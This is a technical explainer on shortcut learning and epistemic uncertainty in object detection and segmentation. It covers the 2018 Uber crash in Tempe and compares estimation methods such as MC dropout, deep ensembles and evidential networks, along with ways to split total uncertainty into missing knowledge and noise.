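A network can learn the wrong thing about an object even when the training data contains plenty of examples of it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many weaknesses of deep learning are symptoms of this problem, which they call shortcut learning. The network learns a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. In a standard example, repeated in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), a model that has seen cows in pastures fails on cows on beaches. The same paper describes how convolutional networks, a common type of image network, tend to rely more on local texture than on overall shape.

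Suppose 95% of the training pictures of no-passing signs have trees in the background and 95% of those of 30 km/h signs have houses. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time on this data and on test pictures from the same roads, but it is wrong about every no-passing sign in front of a house. The rule would be just as accurate on ten times as many pictures with the same proportions. The developers would need to add pictures of the exceptions or give the existing ones more weight. Shortcut errors are therefore epistemic, but the amount of data is a poor guide to how likely they are.

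*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) tests this with buses and trucks, which are mostly white in the datasets it uses. The researchers cropped the pictures to the vehicles, built training sets with four levels of bias from 0.75 to 0.9, and tested on the original, unbiased data. They found that detectors can rely too much on colour or background. Cropping makes the comparison cleaner, but the scenes are simpler than a real street.

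Evidence of the same weakness also exists outside such controlled tests. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors failed after researchers pasted an object into an unusual scene. Larger and more general models also have this weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) found that multimodal language models, which take both images and text, are still highly susceptible to accidental cues when recognising everyday objects.

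### Errors in detection and segmentation

Missing knowledge can cause a detector to mislabel an object, misplace its boundaries, or be wrong about whether an object is there at all, whereas a classifier can only return a wrong label.

A missed object is the hardest error to notice from the output, because the detector returns no box and so no score that could look suspicious. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that badly degraded images may yield few detections or none, often with high confidence that nothing is there. They attribute many detector failures to a gradual loss of image quality rather than to new kinds of object. As with water on the lens, training on degraded images could prevent some of these failures, but not those in which the object is completely hidden.

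The detector may also find the object but give it the wrong class, which can mislead any later step that predicts motion from the label. It may instead draw the wrong box. If a van carries pipes that stick out three metres behind its six-metre body, a detector trained only on ordinary vans may box the body alone. In a side view, if this box and the correct one have the same height, their IoU is 6/9, or 0.67. A benchmark that accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 would count this as correct, although a car could still drive into the pipes.

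A segmentation network can label an unknown object as part of its surroundings. If it labels every pixel of a sleigh as "road", the mask shows a clear road. This error barely lowers the overall accuracy, because a sleigh of 5,000 pixels makes up 0.25% of an image with two million. The network can also outline an object correctly but give it the wrong label. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studies this second failure in networks that segment several kinds of foreground object, and attributes it to a change in the cues that accompanied each object in training.

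### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Researchers sometimes use accidents to illustrate epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, mention a crash that killed the driver of a self-driving car, which others had attributed to extremely rare circumstances. A later crash has a more detailed public record. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of the labels and predicted paths that the system assigned to her.

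| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
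| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system failed to classify the woman correctly, although it reported no sensor faults and first detected her about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It had a class for pedestrians but never applied it to her. A plausible cause is that the training data had too few examples of people walking beside bicycles, even if people and bicycles were each familiar separately. The log lists neither confidence scores nor training images, so it isn't enough to confirm this. The changing labels also look more like unstable classification than a single confident error.

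Several design decisions allowed the wrong labels to lead to a collision. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, which showed that it was moving across the road. The system treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

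A rough calculation suggests that the path prediction mattered more than the label. When the system first classified the object as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. Braking within its own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring processing delay. The label was wrong, but a bicycle crossing the road would have been enough reason to brake. Instead, the system predicted first that the bicycle would stay still and then that it would travel along the next lane.

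By the time it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, since its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

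Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. The new version changed both classification and path prediction, so the simulation does not show whether either change alone would have prevented the crash.

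## How epistemic uncertainty is estimated

Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty compare the scores a network gives an input under different parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well. If the scores are similar, the training data probably determines the answer for that input, but if they differ, it does not.

The Bayesian form of this idea is the predictive integral:

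p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

D is the training data, θ is one setting of all the network's parameters, and p(y | x, θ) is the score that setting gives to class y for input x. The posterior, p(θ | D), measures how plausible each setting is given the data. The integral averages the scores over all settings, weighted by plausibility. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) note that ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters amounts to finding the most plausible setting and ignoring the rest of the posterior.

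Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. Sampling methods replace it with an average over a small number T of settings:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) · Σ p(y | x, θₜ)

Suppose five versions of the sign reader look at the no-passing sign with a yellow face and give "no passing" scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.08. For a blurred sign they give 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59. The average is 0.60 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.38 for the yellow sign and 0.01 for the blurred one. Only the yellow sign shows much epistemic uncertainty. (Researchers usually measure the disagreement by mutual information, which the next section explains.)

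An estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on which alternative models the developers consider plausible. According to *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), there is no "ground truth" epistemic uncertainty to compare an estimate with, and most methods have settings that directly change how large the estimate is. Researchers therefore usually test estimates indirectly, for example by checking whether they are higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

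### MC dropout and other approximate Bayesian networks

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal units, for example 10%, to zero at every step. Its original purpose is to prevent overfitting, and developers normally switch it off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on. The sign reader processes the same photograph perhaps 20 times, each time with different units set to zero, and returns 20 sets of scores. The average of these scores is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

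Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters and requires only one training run. However, the network needs dropout layers, and 20 forward passes take about 20 times as long as one unless the hardware can run them in parallel.

A more basic weakness is that all the alternatives are thinned copies of one trained network. If that network has learned to rely only on red in the middle of a sign, most of the copies may do the same and classify the ice warning as a speed limit. The spread also depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of zero, every pass gives the same scores, so the estimate is zero for every input, however little the network has learned about it.

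Other approximations describe the posterior more directly. One method learns a distribution for each parameter and then samples parameter values from these distributions. The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change. If the loss barely changes in some direction, the data barely constrains the parameters in that direction, and the approximation gives them a large variance. This requires second derivatives of the loss over the training data, which take a lot of computation for a large network.

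Grünefeld and colleagues avoid the second derivatives by treating all parameters as equally and independently uncertain. The epistemic uncertainty of a class score is then proportional to ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score changes when each parameter changes slightly. Computing this estimate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On synthetic problems, its rank correlation with a much slower reference method ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Their other tests used language models, so the method's value for perception is still unknown.

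### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same task, each from different random starting parameters. Every network processes the image, and as with MC dropout, the average of the scores is the prediction and the disagreement among them is the uncertainty estimate. The networks in an ensemble vary more than the versions of a single network that MC dropout produces, because each ends training with its own parameters.

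Five complete networks need about five times the training, storage and computation of one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) includes EpiNet, a related method that needs fewer resources, in its comparison. EpiNet adds a small trainable part that randomly changes the network's raw outputs. It then runs 20 passes with different random inputs and measures how much the predictions vary.

An ensemble is useful only if its members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) states this as an implicit assumption of the approach. Even with different starting points, all five networks may learn the same shortcut, such as the trees behind the no-passing signs in the previous section, and agree on the wrong answer for a sign in front of a house. Training each network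 on a different random subset of the data creates more variety, but every subset will contain roughly the same proportion of signs with trees behind them.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods using the same type of network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at separating ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar images of textures, plants and animals. Their advantage was smaller in selective prediction, where a model may decline to label the inputs it is least certain about. The single network was highly competitive on that task. An ensemble's extra computation therefore seems easier to justify for finding unfamiliar inputs than for finding errors on familiar ones.

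### Evidential and prior networks

Evidential and prior networks are designed to estimate uncertainty in a single pass. They return a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of just one set. For classification this is normally a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each of the K classes. The distribution concentrates around one set of probabilities when the parameters are large, and is uniform when they all equal 1.

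An evidential network first computes a non-negative number eₖ for each class, which stands for the evidence in its favour. The remaining steps are simple:

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty, also called vacuity. The following evidence values for the two-class sign reader are invented to illustrate the formulas.

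| Input | Evidence for "30 km/h" and "no passing" | Dirichlet parameters | S | p for "30 km/h" | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 30 km/h sign | 18 and 0 | 19 and 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Blurred sign | 49 and 49 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ice warning | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The blurred sign and the ice warning receive the same probabilities but very different values of u. Their Dirichlet distributions also differ. The standard deviation of the probability of "30 km/h" is 0.05 for the blurred sign and 0.29 for the ice warning.

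These formulas cannot represent a confident prediction based on little evidence. Each parameter is at least 1, so a score of 0.95 for one of two classes requires S to be at least 20, and u cannot exceed 0.10. If the network gives the ice warning a score of 0.95 for "30 km/h", its uncertainty estimate will therefore be low even though the prediction is wrong. The method works only if the network has learned in training to assign little evidence to any class when a sign is unfamiliar.

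Developers can encourage this in several ways. The training loss of an evidential network rewards evidence for the correct class and includes a penalty that pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Prior networks are also trained on unfamiliar images, for which they learn to return a flat Dirichlet distribution. Developers must collect these images, and the ones they choose may not resemble what a car later encounters. A posterior network bases the evidence for a class on the number of its training examples and on how densely they occupy the region around the new input's features, so an input in an empty region should receive little evidence.

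An evidential network takes little computation to run because it needs one pass and only small changes to its last layer, but it can be harder to train. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report that one evidential network correctly classified only about 36% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They report that this was nearly 40% below the accuracy of a standard softmax network.

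Pandey and colleagues trace the problem to training examples that receive no evidence for any class. Suppose the sign reader uses a ReLU to turn raw numbers into evidence, and a training picture produces −2 and −3. Both evidence values are zero, and small changes to the raw numbers leave them at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from the picture even though it is correctly labeled. Other common functions reduce the problem but still give very small gradients near zero evidence. Pandey and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that rewards evidence for the correct class in such cases.

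The opposite error can also occur. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a standard evidential network can assign a huge amount of evidence to random noise, because the usual penalty limits evidence for the wrong classes but not for the correct one. An uncertainty estimate should be highest on this kind of input. Hein and colleagues found a similar problem with softmax scores.

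### Density and distance in feature space

The fourth family compares a new input with the training data directly. Developers pass the training images through the network, record their features, and fit a distribution, often a Gaussian, to the features of each class. For a new image, the system computes how dense the training features are around the image's features, or how far the image's features lie from the nearest class. Low density or a large distance counts as high epistemic uncertainty.

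Distances to class means have to account for the spread of each class. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for 30 km/h signs, and a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 8 for no-passing signs. A new sign with a value of 16 is closer to the first mean, but it is three standard deviations from that mean and only one from the second. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to many features and accounts for correlations between them.

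The method needs only a single pass and a little extra storage for the means and spreads. But it fails when feature collapse has placed an unfamiliar input among familiar ones. Fitting a density to many features is also difficult. Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks built on density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

### Matching boxes in object detection

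Repeated classifications are easy to compare because each position in the output always holds the score for the same class. But a detector returns a list of boxes whose number and order can change from one pass to the next, so the system must match boxes that refer to the same object before it can measure their spread.

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering procedure from earlier work with MC dropout. The procedure sorts the boxes from all the passes by confidence, then takes them one at a time. A box joins an existing cluster if it has the same label and its IoU with the cluster exceeds a threshold (0.7 in the paper's experiments). Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The average of the boxes in a cluster becomes the final box, and their variance describes the uncertainty about its position and size.

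Suppose four of five passes find a pedestrian, each with a confidence of 0.9, and place the left edge of the box at pixels 98, 100, 100 and 102. The final edge lies at 100, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels. Yang and colleagues also reduce the confidence when some passes miss the object, by multiplying the highest confidence by the share of passes that found it. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

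The matching rule can hide large disagreements between passes. For the van with protruding pipes in the previous section, the box around the body and the box around the whole load have an IoU of 0.67. If three passes return the first box and two return the second, the threshold of 0.7 can place them in separate clusters. Each cluster then has a small spread, although the two boxes put the end of the vehicle three metres apart. The rule also separates boxes with different labels, so disagreement between "person" and "rider" appears as two boxes with reduced confidence. If every pass misses an object, it has no cluster and therefore no uncertainty estimate.

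Clustering can also merge too many boxes. Yang and colleagues found some clusters with more boxes than passes, either because one pass had detected the same object twice or because the cluster had combined two neighbouring objects. Limiting each pass to one box per cluster made the results slightly worse, because the duplicates then became false detections.

GroupEnsemble obtains several lists of boxes without running the whole detector several times. It works with transformer detectors, in which an encoder condenses the image into features and a decoder searches these features for objects. The decoder starts from a group of learned vectors called object queries, each of which can return one box. An existing training method trains the decoder with five such groups but normally uses only one of them after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and runs them in parallel, blocking any exchange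 of information between them. Each group returns its own complete list of boxes.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with eight classes of road users and vehicles. They also used a version with simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. In the table below, probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) measures the quality of both the boxes and their stated uncertainty, while mean average precision (mAP) measures detection accuracy alone. Higher scores are better for both.

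| Method | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | mAP, clear | Decoder time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 37.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| MC dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 38.5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 17.5 | 38.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with MC dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 39.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

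The standard detector has a low PDQ because it outputs no uncertainty for the locations of its boxes. GroupEnsemble alone performs about as well as MC dropout, and combining the two beats the deep ensemble on PDQ and mAP in both clear and foggy scenes. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, the combination only ties with the deep ensemble on PDQ, at 19.1. The deep ensemble also has the best-calibrated confidence scores on all three datasets. In fog, its calibration error is 12.1, versus 14.0 for the combination.

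All the times cover only the decoder, so the relative slowdown of the complete detector would be smaller. They are also not directly comparable, because MC dropout and GroupEnsemble run their five passes in parallel, while the deep ensemble runs its models one after another to save memory. Using nine query groups instead of five improves GroupEnsemble's estimate, raising its PDQ from 18.8 to 19.7, but increases the decoder time from 18.4 to 26.6 milliseconds.

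The members of the deep ensemble in this comparison also share one encoder and differ only in their decoders and output layers. Five complete networks would have about 216 million parameters instead of 89 million. Sharing the encoder helps isolate the differences between decoders, but it limits what any of the methods can detect. If the encoder has discarded the feature that distinguishes an unknown object from a car, every decoder receives the same incomplete information. The study did not test unknown classes, so it cannot show how much this limits detection.

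### Evidence for the edges of a box

An evidential detector needs no matching because it makes one pass. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) adapts the small version of YOLOv8, a widely used fast detector. For each edge of a box, YOLOv8 divides the possible distances from a reference point into 16 bins and spreads probability over them. Ev-YOLO replaces these probabilities with evidence, so that each edge has its own Dirichlet distribution and an uncertainty of 16/S, where S is the total evidence plus 16. If the evidence for an edge adds up to 144, the uncertainty is 16/160, or 0.10. If it adds up to 16, the uncertainty is 16/32, or 0.50.

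Ev-YOLO treats the class label differently because YOLOv8 predicts separately whether each class is present. For each class, Ev-YOLO computes evidence for and against its presence, which amounts to a two-way Dirichlet distribution.

Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained both detectors on 6,481 images from KITTI, a driving dataset, and tested them on another 1,000. Without further training, they also tested the detectors on nuScenes and on MUSES, which contains scenes in bad weather. All tests covered only cars and pedestrians. The accuracy figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5 for a correct box. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty separates incorrect boxes from correct ones.

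| Measure | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, YOLOv8 | 90.95 | 6.05 | 17.80 |
| mAP, Ev-YOLO | 86.30 | 6.70 | 17.32 |
| AUROC, YOLOv8 (entropy) | 79.08 | 82.76 | 88.45 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO (entropy) | 94.43 | 98.17 | 97.93 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO (K/S) | 93.09 | 95.32 | 93.48 |

Ev-YOLO is much better at ranking its own errors, but it loses 4.65 points of accuracy on familiar data. The better ranking does not depend on K/S, the dedicated measure of missing evidence. Entropy, which measures how widely the ordinary probabilities are spread over the bins, separates correct from incorrect boxes even better than K/S in all three tests. Evidential training therefore appears to have improved the probabilities themselves, and K/S added nothing in this comparison.

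The high AUROC values under unfamiliar conditions cover only the boxes that the detector returns. On MUSES, Ev-YOLO reaches an AUROC above 95 but an mAP of only 6.70. A car could use the uncertainty to discard bad boxes, but this would not recover pedestrians the detector missed. The study reports no running times and no comparison with ensembles or MC dropout, and each detector was trained with a single random seed.

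### A value for every pixel

Segmentation does not need matching either, because each pixel has the same position in every pass. Each method can return an uncertainty map with one value per pixel. The map shows where in a scene epistemic uncertainty is high, but the system still has to decide which uncertain pixels form an object. Uncertainty along an ordinary boundary, such as between a sidewalk and a hedge, can look like uncertainty about something unknown.

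*Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) combines the density approach with sampling. The method projects each LiDAR scan onto an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel contains a point's three coordinates, its distance, and the strength of the reflected light. A segmentation network turns these five values into 32 features. The method models the features of each class as a mixture of two Gaussians and assigns each pixel the class under which its features are most likely.

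A standard mixture has one fixed mean and variance for each feature in each component. The researchers also estimate how uncertain those means and variances are, given the training data. They then draw 20 slightly different sets of mixtures, and each set predicts the class of every pixel from the same single run of the network. The entropy of the 20 predictions for a pixel measures the uncertainty. It is zero if all 20 are "fence", and 0.61 if 14 are "fence" and six are "pole".

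The method was tested on SemanticKITTI, a LiDAR dataset with 19 classes and an additional outlier class that includes trash bins, placards and animals. The outlier class was left out of training, and the test measured how well each method found its pixels. All methods used the same underlying network.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean IoU on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 70.41 | 76.00 | 56.37 |
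| MC dropout | 73.64 | 75.92 | 57.15 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.03 | 76.48 | 57.17 |
| Fixed Gaussian mixtures | 87.62 | 48.84 | 57.60 |
| Sampled Gaussian mixtures | 91.06 | 40.14 | 57.71 |

The sampled mixtures perform best on every measure, but most of their gain over the deep ensemble comes from replacing the ordinary classifier with Gaussian mixtures. That change adds about 14.6 of the 18 points of AUROC, and sampling the mixtures adds the other 3.4. The comparison also disadvantages MC dropout and ensembles, because the researchers score them by total predictive entropy, which includes noise and ambiguity, rather than by disagreement alone. In one scene, the ensemble gave high scores along the border between sidewalk and vegetation but missed a placard.

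An FPR95 of 40.14 is still high for use on a road, since it means about 20,000 false alarms in a scan with 50,000 normal pixels. Many occur on thin or poorly segmented objects such as poles, fences and cyclists. The study's outlier maps use a simpler rule that flags the 5% of pixels with the highest uncertainty, so it always flags something, even if the data contains no unknown object.

The vote also discards information that a density method could use. Suppose an animal's features lie far from every class but always slightly nearer to "fence" than to the others. All 20 sets of mixtures could then vote for "fence" and give the animal an uncertainty of zero, even though the density at its features is extremely low under every set.

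Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner do not report running times. Their settings imply 20 × 19 × 2 × 32 (about 24,000) one-dimensional Gaussian calculations per pixel, or about 1.6 billion for a full scan. These calculations are easy to run in parallel, but only a measurement on a vehicle's hardware would show whether they are faster than a few extra passes through the network.

### Whether evidential networks measure missing knowledge

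Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink as the training data grows and vanish in the limit. Critics argue that the uncertainty learned by evidential networks does neither. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* made an early version of this argument. Shen and colleagues found an error in its proofs but reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

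Their analysis covers a broad group of evidential and prior networks. In the usual setup, training pushes the Dirichlet parameters for an input x towards a fixed target:

αₖ = 1 + p(k | x) / λ

Here p(k | x) is the true probability of class k, and λ is the weight of the penalty that keeps the distribution close to flat. The true probabilities add up to one, so S is K + 1/λ for every familiar input. With two classes and λ = 0.01, S is 102 and the uncertainty K/S is about 0.02. With λ = 0.1, S is 12 and the uncertainty is about 0.17. The formula does not include the number of training images, so the developers' choice of λ determines the result.

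The theorem describes a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real networks may behave differently, so Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty on familiar images stayed almost constant. They conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, trained to give a large S to familiar images and a small S to others.

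In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution that evidential networks ought to learn and find that the networks do not reproduce it. They also note that many applications need only relative uncertainty values. To find unfamiliar signs, for example, a system only has to rank the ice warning above the 30 km/h sign, whether their values are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1.

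Defenders of the method rely on this point. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, accepts that the method does not measure epistemic uncertainty exactly but treats it as a useful heuristic. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead interpret K/S as "distributional" uncertainty, which concerns the class probabilities for a given input. They reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's parameters, which an evidential network leaves out because it has only one setting of them. This clarifies what K/S means, but Liu and colleagues agree that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data.

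The evidence on ranking is mixed. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, evidential and posterior networks were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images and consistently did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction. But Ev-YOLO ranked its incorrect boxes well, possibly because it works with 16 bins per edge and a yes-or-no decision per class, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The poor accuracy that Pandey and colleagues observed with 100 classes would fit this explanation, but no experiment has isolated how the number of classes affects these rankings.

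As a more thorough remedy, Shen and colleagues trained several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty did behave as the definition requires, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and finding errors on two collections of small photographs. The evidential network needs only one pass in use, but developers must first train the whole set of ordinary networks. It will also learn any shortcut those networks share.

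## How estimates are split into missing knowledge and noise

Suppose the developers of the sign reader can afford to label another thousand pictures. The network would learn something new from no-passing signs with yellow faces, but not from distant signs that have shrunk to grey smears. Both can produce an average score near 0.5, so developers who label the most uncertain pictures would spend much of their budget on smears. On the road, driving closer helps the network read a distant sign but may not help it read an unfamiliar one.

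Deep ensembles, MC dropout and other methods that return several predictions for one input can be used to separate missing knowledge from noise. Noise should make every prediction less confident, while missing knowledge should make the predictions disagree.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly a set of scores is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

The sum runs over the classes, and the result is in bits. With two classes, the entropy is 0 for scores of 1 and 0, and 1 bit for scores of 0.5 and 0.5. If T models return the predictions p₁ to p_T, with the average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

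H(p̄) = (1/T) · Σ H(pₜ) + I

The first part, the expected entropy, estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the entropy of the individual predictions. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average drop in uncertainty about the label if we learned which model was right.

If every model gives "30 km/h" a score of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit. Each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If half of the models instead give a score of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.92 bits, and nearly all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

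### Splitting the variance instead

The variance offers an alternative, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies to each class separately. For a class c, let y be 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, and let p be a model's score for that class. Then

Var(y) = E[p · (1 − p)] + Var(p)

where the mean and variance on the right are taken over the models. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The table applies both splits to the two cases above and to the blurred sign and the yellow no-passing sign from the previous section, each of which had five predictions.

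| Predictions | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Blurred sign | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| Yellow sign | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With only two classes, the splits lead to the same conclusions here. With many classes, mutual information is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the models disagree about "car" and "truck" or about "road" and "person". Label-wise variance does show this, but it is small for any class with a low average score. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), where m is the class's average score. For a class with an average of 0.01, the limit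 is about 0.01, however strongly the models disagree.

Toure and Stephens divide the variance of each class's scores by twice their mean. Suppose half of the models give "person" a score of 0.02 and the other half give it 0. The variance is 0.0001, the same as if the scores were 0.51 and 0.49. Dividing gives 0.005 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. In a test on retina photographs, Toure and Stephens used the divided values for the severe grades to decide which images to refer to a doctor. Their measure of missed severe cases was 34.7% lower than with mutual information and 56.2% lower than with plain variance.

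The sum of these values over the classes approximates the mutual information, but the approximation is poor when the models disagree strongly. For the scores of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.92. Toure and Stephens provide a skewness-based warning for unreliable values, but it would not flag this case because the scores are symmetric around their average.

### Conflict or ignorance

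Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. They compare two sets of predictions that each average 0.5. In the first, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. In the second, half of the scores are exactly 0 and half are exactly 1. The second set expresses some knowledge, because it rules out every probability between 0 and 1. Yet its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, while the even spread gets 0.28 bits, with the other 0.72 counted as aleatoric. A car that raised an alarm when mutual information reached 0.5 bits would therefore miss the case of complete ignorance.

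The variance ranks the two sets in the same order, with an epistemic part of 0.25 for the opposed certainties and 0.08 for the even spread. It does better on another requirement from Wimmer and colleagues, that epistemic uncertainty should stay constant when the whole spread moves without changing its width, for example from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85. The variance is 0.013 in both positions, while the mutual information, calculated from the formula, rises from 0.039 to 0.043 bits. Wimmer and colleagues report a larger rise, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. Grünefeld and colleagues say they prefer the variance because it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. This is true for the shift but not for the comparison with complete ignorance.

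Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before training, a network has learned nothing, so its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two have the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy. The difference is then at best a lower bound on the noise.

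Wimmer and colleagues also found inconsistencies in experiments, where they trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on increasing shares of two image datasets, from 1% to 100%. The noise in the images did not change, but in three of the four tests the aleatoric estimate fell as the amount of data grew. The estimates made with less data therefore included some missing knowledge as well as noise.

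In another test, networks that had learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones received random polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase in uncertainty was epistemic, while with the ensemble, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. Developers could therefore get different explanations for an uncertain prediction depending on the method, even with the same training data.

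### Uncertainty measures as a consequence of the loss

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply that these measures follow from the choice of loss function and need no separate justification. They take outcomes that a model considers likely, score the true probabilities against them, and average the resulting loss over the models. This average splits into a bias, a variance between the models and an average entropy. The variance term is the mutual information under the logarithmic loss, which is standard for training classifiers, and the variance of the scores under the squared loss, so one procedure produces both splits.

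This explains the behaviour that Wimmer and colleagues criticise. Under the logarithmic loss, the variance term measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. The term is largest when half the scores are 0 and half are 1, because every score is then as far as possible from the average of 0.5. It is smaller when the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because many of them lie close to that average.

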